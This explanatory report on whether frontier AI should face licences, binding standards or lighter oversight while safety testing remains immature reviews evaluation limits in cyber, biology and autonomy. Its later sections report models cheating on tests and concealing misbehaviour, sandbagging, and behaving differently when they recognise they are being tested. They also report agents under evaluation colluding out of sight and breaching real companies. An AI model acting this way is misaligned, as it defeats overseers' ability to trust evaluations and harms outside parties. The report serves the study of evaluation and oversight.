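# Licences, mandatory standards or lighter oversight for advanced AI while safety evaluation is immature

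## What evaluations, standards and licences are

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Governments have to decide how closely to oversee the developers. Some people want a developer to hold a licence before it may train or release a frontier model. Others would accept binding safety standards without a licence, and others think voluntary commitments and light reporting duties are enough for now. Much of the disagreement arises because no existing test reliably shows whether a frontier model is safe. The debate is also hard to follow because people use "standard", "audit" and "licence" to mean quite different things.

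A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides model development into three stages. First, the developer secures a data centre, typically with thousands of specialised chips. It then trains the model by starting with random weights and adjusting them as the program processes enormous amounts of data. One such effort is called a training run. Finally, the developer deploys the model, either through a website or other interface it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download and modify. Most users interact with a system, which combines the model with filters, standing instructions and perhaps tools such as a web browser.

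### Safety evaluations

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold.

Capability tests are the most familiar kind of evaluation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how evaluators set a threshold at which a capability would unlock severe harm, then give the model proxy tasks to estimate how close it is to that threshold. They need proxies because they cannot, for example, watch an amateur build a bioweapon with AI help, but they can check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. A high score is an ambiguous warning because, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out, a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to guide a non-expert all the way to a weapon. Developers also cannot test all the time, so in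 practice they choose a result somewhat short of the threshold as the signal to strengthen their precautions.

A model's tendency to do something, which the literature often calls "propensity", is separate from its ability to do it. For example, a model may know how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon and still refuse to do it (*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, 2026). Evaluators measure tendency by putting the model in a range of situations and recording how it behaves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) uses "alignment evaluations" to mean tests of whether a system is inclined to use its capabilities for harm, for instance because it pursues goals that its users did not intend.

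Safeguards are measures a developer adds to prevent harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous answers and monitoring accounts. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) counts tests of their effectiveness as safety evaluations, along with tests of cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards.

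One kind of evaluation cannot replace another. Suppose a developer tests the system on its website and shows that the filters stop nearly every request for help with a pathogen. If the developer later publishes the model's weights, users can run the model without the filters. The finding about the filters then no longer applies, but an earlier measurement of what the model knows about pathogens still does. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024) lists "model evaluation" and "system evaluation" as separate terms. A law that requires only that developers test for safety does not specify which kind of evaluation they must do.

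### Standards, and the duty to follow them

In everyday speech a standard is a level that something has to reach, but the World Trade Organization's rules on technical barriers to trade define it as a type of document. Under those rules, a recognised body approves the document, which gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and the processes behind them, "with which compliance is not mandatory". If compliance is mandatory, the document is a "technical regulation". An explanatory note adds that standards can be either mandatory or voluntary in the international vocabulary from which the rules borrow. A mandatory standard combines a text that describes good practice with a legal mandate to follow it, and a government obtains the two separately. Experts can write the text years before a legislature imposes the mandate, or a legislature can impose a duty first and leave experts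 to write the text afterwards.

A standard can take two forms. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method open. For example, it might require a system to block at least a stated share of requests for help with pathogens under a stated attack. A process standard sets steps, whatever their outcome. It might require the developer to run an attack of that kind before release, record what happened and have someone outside the product team review it. Management-based regulation is similar to a process standard. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which drew on food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, describes it as directing organisations to plan towards public goals while leaving them flexible about how to get there. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) summarises it as requiring firms to evaluate the risks their own business generates and develop a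 plan for managing them.

Regulators often prefer performance standards because they leave engineers free to find a better method. Under the World Trade Organization's code, standards bodies should specify performance rather than design "wherever appropriate". But a performance standard needs a number that people trust. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulators could set minimum performance for AI where both human and machine results are objectively measurable, as in analysing medical scans, but that most human activities have no generally agreed metrics. As a fallback, it proposes that an AI system should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This bar is workable for reading scans, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for unrelated purposes.

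### Disclosure, audit and licence

A disclosure duty requires a company to give information to the public. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from registration, which requires a company to give information to the government. The information may concern the organisation (how it makes decisions about AI), a particular system (what data went into it, how it scored on tests) or a single output (whether a machine produced it, and why it came out as it did). Disclosure is comparatively easy to legislate because a regulator can ask for everything "material" without first deciding what counts as safe, but checking that the statements are true takes more work.

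Guha and colleagues describe AI audits as verifying that a system performs as its maker claims and assessing whether it complies with any existing regulations or industry standards. A company's own staff may carry out an audit, or a customer may audit its supplier. An independent audit requires an outside party that, under the usual accounting definition, earns nothing from the company except the audit fee. A stricter definition would rule out the fee as well. Auditors also need criteria to audit against. Financial auditors have one set of documents on how companies should report their finances and another on how to verify those reports. AI has no settled equivalent of either, and New York City twice delayed enforcing its audit law for hiring software amid requests to clarify what the audits required.

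A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The body that grants it reviews the case and deliberates first. Registration, in its pure form, is mostly a formality that lets the government know who is doing what. Some registration schemes work as licensing, however. The United States "registers" a pesticide only after officials have weighed the costs and benefits of its use.

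A licence does not have to depend on a test of the product. A government could license an AI developer based only on its security, staff and record-keeping. Approval regulation is narrower. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it proceeds, and uses the results to decide whether it may. The paper's model case is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may be sold in the United States. Because the regulator can refuse approval based on the tests, a firm that expects the regulator to apply a higher standard than its own has reason to test more than it otherwise would.

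AI licensing proposals differ over what the permission should cover, and the reason is that different harms arise at different points:

- A licence for the developer covers its conduct across everything it makes, but implies no judgement about any particular model.
- A licence for the training run, or for the data centre that hosts it, deals with dangers that come before release. Smith's example is a poorly secured cluster from which a rival country steals the finished model. By then a release licence is too late.
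- A licence for the model ties permission to a specific set of weights. Developers update their models often, and updates can change behaviour, so the regulator has to say which changes need fresh permission.
- A licence for the release covers a way of making the model available. The same weights may be acceptable behind a filtered website and unacceptable as a public download.

Governments can combine these. Smith imagines Microsoft holding a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI applying for one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. He also allows for a single permission at the outset with conditions that apply throughout, or a deployment licence with requirements on how the developer trained the model. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a process that borrows from aircraft type certification. The regulator first authorises training. During training, it sets the requirements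 for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. The regulator must be satisfied with the results before it issues a "deployment card", which states the conditions of use.

### Four choices inside "mandatory or voluntary"

Governments can adjust at least four aspects of AI oversight independently, though participants in the debate often speak as if oversight varied only from voluntary to mandatory.

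Rules for advanced AI differ in what they compel. A law can require a developer to publish a document, follow a procedure, run a test, reach a result or obtain permission. Carpenter and Ezell stress that a law can force companies to test, submit to audits or disclose information without giving any official the power to refuse a release. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, took this approach by requiring developers of certain models to report test results to the government.

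Someone then has to decide what standard developers must meet. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats legislation, regulation and voluntary standards as separate levels, each of which can be vague or specific. A statute might require "reasonable care" and leave a regulator to name the necessary tests and a standards body to describe how to run them. It might instead require only that developers state their own standard and meet it.

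Rules can apply before or after a product's release. Rules that apply before release can prevent harm, but they cause delay even when they don't work. Rules that apply afterwards, such as liability for damage or a power to order a product's withdrawal, can draw on evidence from real use, but some of that evidence comes from people being hurt. Drug regulators use both kinds. They decide whether to approve a medicine before it goes on sale, and they can change its label or remove it later.

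The last choice is who carries the burden of proof. In drug approval, the company must persuade the regulator with evidence it has assembled. In an ordinary lawsuit, the injured person must show harm and fault. The burden matters more when tests are poor, because many cases then end without a clear answer, and the side that carries the burden loses them.

To see how the settings combine, imagine a company called Alder that plans to release a model through its own website in three weeks. Its tests suggest that the model is somewhat better than a web search at helping people with little training solve problems in laboratory work on a dangerous virus. Alder's filters stop nearly all such requests, but two outside specialists got past them in an afternoon by rewording their questions. Nobody knows how much this help would matter in a real laboratory. Alder's managers think the model is safe enough.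 The table gives a typical version of each of five regimes that Alder might face.

| Regime | What the law compels | Who sets the bar for release | When officials can act | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing specific to AI | Alder | After release, under general law | An objector must show harm or a breach of general law |
| Compulsory disclosure | Publication of listed information | Alder | Once a statement is missing or false | Officials must show the omission or falsehood |
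| Compulsory independent audit | An outside check against written criteria | Alder | Once the auditor reports a failure | Alder must satisfy the auditor that it met the criteria |
| Compulsory testing without a veto | Listed tests, with results to a regulator | Alder | Warnings before release, penalties for skipped tests | Alder must show that it ran the tests |
| Licence | Permission before release | The regulator | Before release | Alder must show that the model meets the bar |

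Under voluntary testing, government evaluators may ask to examine the model. Alder can agree, agree on its own terms or decline, and it can release the model on the planned day whatever the evaluators find. US federal policy currently leans towards voluntary testing. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators and barred interpreting the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

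Compulsory disclosure would make the virus result and the specialists' success public. Customers, journalists and legislators could respond, and Alder might postpone the release out of embarrassment, but no official could order it to. One drawback is that if the duty covered only tests a company had run, a company that never hired the specialists would have no findings from them to publish.

If the law requires an independent audit, the outcome depends on the audit criteria. Suppose the criterion is whether Alder followed its own written procedure. The auditor finds that engineers changed the filter after the last round of tests without repeating them, and Alder has to correct this. But the auditor can't give an opinion on whether the virus result is acceptable unless a standard defines "acceptable".

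Compulsory testing without a veto requires Alder to bring in the specialists, which disclosure alone did not. The regulator sees the results before Alder releases the model. It can question the company, warn hospitals and laboratories, or ask the legislature for more power, but it cannot stop the release.

A licence requirement reverses the default. Because its evidence is inconclusive, Alder cannot release the model until the regulator is persuaded to approve it. The regulator might attach conditions, such as a ban on publishing the weights. It might also refuse a harmless model or approve one that later causes great harm.

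Three of these five regimes are mandatory but still let Alder decide whether to release. Asking whether the rules should be mandatory is therefore too broad to settle much, and an objection to a licence is not by itself an objection to an audit.

These distinctions are pressing because safety tests are immature. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* described the science of AI evaluation in January 2024 as "very much in its infancy", and *International Agreements on AI Safety* reported a year later that nobody yet knew how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. People who accept that description draw different conclusions from it. Some would hold off on binding rules, arguing that a rule based on a bad measurement will block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Others argue that a developer that cannot show its model to be safe should have to wait. A third group would keep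 the law binding but apply it to things officials can check without judging whether a model is safe, such as whether a company ran its tests and reported them honestly.

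## What safety evaluations can and cannot show today

People who call safety evaluation immature may mean that the tests measure the wrong thing, that results vary between runs, or that nobody knows what score should count as a failure. A test can have one of these problems without the others, and the remedies differ. Judging how far the tests fall short therefore requires a more exact definition of "mature".

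### What a mature test would need

A test is valid if it measures the danger in question. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The test measures fairly directly whether a model knows more practical virology than virologists do, but it is only a proxy for what an amateur could do with a chatbot's help.

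A repeatable test gives about the same result when someone reruns it or runs it in a slightly different but equally reasonable way. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the test. The same model might therefore pass a 90% requirement in one format and fail it in another. Outsiders also need the test materials to repeat a test. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that developers routinely withhold these materials, and that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to check.

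Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get the best performance they can from a model. It is adequate if a skilled and patient user could not get much more out of the model than the evaluators did. A model that fails to break into a practice computer in ten minutes might succeed with the better tools and whole day that a determined attacker would give it.

A safety test is predictive if the models that score worse on it go on to do more harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. For rare catastrophes, it is hard even to find out how well a test predicts. Driving tests can be checked against records of how many people crashed after passing, but nobody has a comparable record for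 AI-assisted pandemics.

Tests also have to resist gaming by developers and by models. A developer can train a model on the test questions, either deliberately or because the text it collected happened to include them. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that, in a 2025 index of company transparency, no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model can also find a shortcut to a high score, such as reading the hidden answer file.

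A good medical test comes with two error rates, one for missed cases and one for false alarms. The equivalents for an AI safety evaluation are the rates of false clearances, in which a dangerous model passes, and false blocks, in which an acceptably safe model fails. To calculate these rates, evaluators would have to run the test on many models whose danger they already knew, and they have no such set of models for the gravest harms.

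Even a perfect measurement needs an agreed pass mark. Experts could all accept that the model from Alder, the imaginary company, makes an amateur 20% more likely to complete a dangerous procedure, and still disagree about whether 20% is too much. The public often cannot see what the pass mark is. A typical company claim is that an outside team found no added biological risk "above threshold", but Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that developers almost never publish the protocol or their reasons for choosing that threshold.

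### What access and money can fix

Evaluators can also do poor work because they lack staff, time or access to the model. Governments can ease those shortages with funding or legislation, but neither will produce a valid test if scientists don't know how to build one.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards switched on, possibly because companies gave them no other version. Companies' own testing had similar gaps. Google's published evaluations of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model, although customers could remove the safeguards by retraining versions of it on data they chose.

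Some evaluators now have better access to the models they test. In June 2026 METR, a research non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, examined OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version as well as the finished one and let the evaluators read the model's raw reasoning. However, OpenAI had a legal right to block publication of any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the exercise as formal oversight. Even with the better access, METR could not produce a measurement of the model's abilities that it trusted, and a better contract would not obviously have solved this.

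Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. This money could pay for a lot of laboratory trials, but someone would still have to decide how much extra help for an amateur is too much.

### Finding a capability and ruling one out

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. If a model breaks into a test computer, testers know it can do so, even if it fails on later attempts. If it doesn't break in, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell which.

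Safety evaluations can underestimate what a model can do, as happened in a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, could exploit a common type of memory error in software. The model originally succeeded in 5% of cases. A different team then built a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. With the new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of the errors on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. An official who had seen only the first figure could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the model was almost harmless in this area.

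The difficulty also affects early warning. Developers who act on results below the danger threshold assume that a weaker "precursor" ability will appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the gap between the two may be shorter than the interval between tests, or that both may appear together. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task may also learn what it lacks from material a user supplies.

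They do accept that tests could rule out some kinds of misuse. Misuse depends on what a human attacker can get the model to do, so evaluators need only be better than the attacker at bringing out its abilities. Evaluators might manage this by testing a version without safety training, or by retraining the model for the dangerous task, provided that nobody steals the weights and catches up. This could work against amateurs, and less plausibly against a state. It doesn't help with a model that pursues its own aims, because such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

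Cyber security results since 2024 mostly support Barnett and Thiergart. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's evaluator of frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that performance was still rising when the budget ran out, so the result was another lower bound on what a model can do.

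Randomised trials are more encouraging. Researchers give a model to some volunteers and not to others, then compare how they do. A large enough trial can put a statistical upper bound on how much the model helped people like them, which fits the exception Barnett and Thiergart made for misuse. But the bound applies only to those volunteers, using those models, in the time they had.

### Cyber attacks

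Evaluators have made the most convincing progress in measuring models' ability to carry out cyber attacks, partly because success is easy to recognise. UK AISI uses "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

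Such challenges test one skill at a time, so UK AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

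These results are strong evidence of what the model can do, but only a rough guide to how often it succeeds. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. UK AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed there only weeks before, getting stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. UK AISI warned at the time that this failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

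Validity is the ranges' weakest point. They contain no human defenders and lack much of the defensive software that real companies run. A model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, and it starts with access to the network. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. That may be enough for a hospital with old computers to know, but it leaves out most of what a regulator worried about a national electricity grid needs to know.

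UK AISI is also running out of hard tasks. In its separate collection of narrower problems, only six would take a human expert eight hours or more, based on timed attempts or estimates. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five, and solved the sixth every time once testers removed the limit. UK AISI says that without the limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. It keeps the limit to compare models over time, and accepts that the scores understate what the models can do. It is now building harder ranges with active defences.

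### Biological weapons

In biology, the results of proxy tests depend heavily on whether the work takes place on a screen or at a laboratory bench.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little biology experience on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had expert scores for four of the sets, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

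The laboratory evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with AI models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. Between June and August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

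In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This appears to contrast sharply with the fourfold gain on computer-based problems, and it suggests that results on such problems can overstate what a beginner will be able to do in a laboratory.

But the trial was much less informative than its size suggests, because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Having that estimate is still a point in the study's favour, since few claims about AI safety come with any estimate of how often the test would miss a real effect.

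There were also signs that AI helped modestly. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a post hoc analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A randomised trial can supply an upper limit like the top of that range, but Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

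A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), further weakens the reassuring reading. It used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one task, joining pieces of DNA. The original coding counted 56 of the 60 AI-group participants who requested materials as having chosen the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their final attempt and another four had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who had a workable plan, 12 (about 41%) succeeded.

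Nobody can know how the other 31 would have done with correct advice, but part of what looked like a barrier of manual skill was bad information from the models, which is much easier for developers to improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and they suggest that a new trial could find a larger effect. That forecast is based on transcripts, and it would take a new trial to confirm it.

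Of the four areas considered here, biology has the most realistic test, but the test took a summer to run and the results appeared the following February, after developers had replaced the models. The field also had no pass mark to judge the results against. Hong and colleagues note the lack of consensus on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful.

### Autonomy

Autonomy tests measure how much work a model can do without supervision. This matters partly because a model that could do AI research by itself could speed up the development of its successors.

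METR tests models on a set of software tasks. Its main measure is the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's imprecise but usable estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure because it cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it added code to its early submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The result depended largely on how METR chose to score these attempts.

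| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

No row is obviously right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when perhaps it could, and counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

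METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable approach when the main test fails, but part of the evidence came from the developer, and the trend is useful only while progress continues to follow it.

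### Tendencies and loss of control

Tests of what a model can do are more informative the closer it performs to its full ability, but tests of what it tends to do may be misleading if it adjusts its behaviour to look good. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how it behaves.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on the 2025 paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. It found that models sometimes reasoned explicitly about being tested, and that this awareness reduced their covert misbehaviour. A clean result in such a test therefore partly reflects how the model behaves when it suspects it is being watched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities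 could go undetected. It also says that reliable testing before release is harder than it was a year earlier. In June 2026, METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment and showing substantial awareness of its situation.

Evaluators can build "honeypots", staged situations in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. They learn something important if the model attempts the harm, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that they learn little if it doesn't, since a capable model might recognise the trap. A model might also underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Retraining the model on the task can sometimes bring out the hidden ability, but only if humans can supply examples of success, which they can't do for an attack that no human has thought of.

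METR's view of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that safety test results can be hard to interpret. The model had some undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed them, because OpenAI would then probably have noticed worse tendencies too. But if a future model showed far fewer such tendencies, METR says it might become more worried, since the model might have learned to hide them. METR supports this argument with facts about how OpenAI trains and monitors its models. On this reasoning, better behaviour in a test could count for or against a model, depending on how the developer achieved it. METR thinks evaluators cannot settle the matter with ordinary testing before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

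For now, the main reason to think a model won't escape human control is that it lacks the ability. METR therefore concentrated on measuring capability, which it judged the more important limit on current models, but this was the measurement that failed.

### Faults in the tests themselves

Some problems come from how people write and run tests, whatever risk the tests cover. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 articles on tests for language models, examined construct validity, which is how well a test measures the abstract quality it is meant to measure. The tasks in a test of "reasoning" or "safety" may be only weakly related to that quality. The review warns that this can lead to policy without a sound basis in evidence, and it offers a checklist for designing new tests.

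Even tests with definite right answers contain a surprising number of mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, asks models to fix real software problems and runs automatic checks on the repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these had faulty checks, which rejected correct solutions. Frontier models had also seen some of the problems in training. Because faulty checks lower scores and prior exposure raises them, nobody can correct the scores just by adding or subtracting a few points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, of June 2026, accompanied an update to FrontierMath, the research group's collection of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

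Thousands of people had reason to look closely at these two benchmarks, yet the errors lasted a long time. Neither benchmark is a safety test, but safety tests whose questions and scoring rules stay private get much less scrutiny.

In 2026 some tests also caused harm outside the laboratory. During an OpenAI cyber evaluation in July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

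Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

These incidents are better evidence of ability than most formal scores because the targets were real. They also show that a model under test can cause harm outside the test. In the Hugging Face case, the model gamed the evaluation by attacking an outside company.

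The table rates the four areas of risk against the criteria for a mature test. The entries are judgements based on evidence up to 2026, and "partial" means good enough to inform a decision but not to settle one.

| Criterion | Cyber attacks | Biological weapons | Autonomy | Tendencies and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Good for weakly defended networks, unknown for defended ones | Weak for question tests, partial for laboratory trials | Partial, mainly for software work | Weak, since good conduct may reflect awareness of the test |
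| Repeatability | Partial, with about ten attempts per model | Weak, with a single large laboratory trial | Weak for models that often cheat | Weak, since results shift with the format |
| Elicitation | Incomplete, with scores still rising at the budget limit | Incomplete, since models alone often beat assisted novices | Uncertain where cheating replaces honest attempts | Poor if a model holds back |
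| Prediction of harm in use | Partial, with some support from real breaches | Weak, since no trial covers the whole path to a weapon | Weak | Very weak |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak, as the Hugging Face attack showed | Partial, stronger at the bench than on a screen | Weak, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed | Very weak |
| Known error rates | None for a verdict of "safe" | Chance of a missed effect known for one trial | Wide intervals, and no rate of wrong verdicts | None |
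| Agreed pass mark | None across the field | None, with no consensus on meaningful help | Company thresholds only | None |

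## The argument that binding rules are premature

No current test can certify a frontier model as safe, and many companies, governments and researchers have concluded that binding standards and licences should wait. Few of them set out the whole argument, but its strongest version has four steps:

1. Present tests cannot separate acceptably safe models from dangerous ones.
2. A binding standard or licence needs a criterion that officials can measure. Without one it becomes arbitrary, because officials decide by instinct, or empty, because every model meets it.
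3. Badly set rules do harm, and governments find them hard to undo.
4. Lighter oversight keeps the risk tolerable while the science develops.

Someone who thinks frontier AI is extremely dangerous could accept the first three claims and still reject the conclusion. If the risk in the meantime is intolerable, even a crude rule may be better than waiting. And if bad rules did little harm, a legislature could pass a poor one now and improve it later.

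### Who has held this view, and who has moved

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), Anthropic estimated that agreeing on safety standards and comprehensive evaluation methods could take "months to years". It thought rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It still wanted a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, summarise their tests when they released a model, and tell the truth about whether they had followed the framework. Anthropic suggested that the threshold might be annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. One aim of the law was to stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they were already making voluntarily.

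The British government made a similar argument in February 2024. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024) said AI would ultimately require legislation "once understanding of risk has matured", but that legislating too soon could stifle innovation and burden businesses. Ministers expected voluntary oversight to become inadequate eventually. Computer Weekly reported that their consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), called voluntary measures likely to be "incommensurate to the risk" and offered initial thinking on binding requirements for a few companies.

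Anthropic and the British government objected to the timing of binding rules. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, would regulate risky uses of AI instead of the models themselves. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen will never help someone do harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case against treating safety as a property of models. If these three are right, better tests will not make model licences a good idea.

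Free-market writers have mostly stressed the harm rules do. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2023) argued that licensing favours large companies, which can afford to deal with the bureaucracy, and that an AI regulator could interfere in nearly every sector of the economy.

Anthropic has since given up the claim that lighter oversight is enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei defends his company's earlier caution. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He now wants compulsory outside testing and a government power to block releases. He attributes the change mainly to new evidence of danger, especially the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still accepts that tests are immature, and the policy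 framework that accompanied the essay describes the discipline of evaluating frontier AI as "young" (Anthropic, 2026).

Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their position less. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they still oppose restrictions on what companies may release. However, they count transparency and auditing requirements as common ground with people who are more alarmed about AI, and they regret the lack of federal action on these requirements.

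The US government has changed its practice more than its laws. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2026) says the administration was staunchly pro-innovation before Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. He says an "ad hoc licensing regime" has been emerging since then.

### Frontier AI against the conditions for approval

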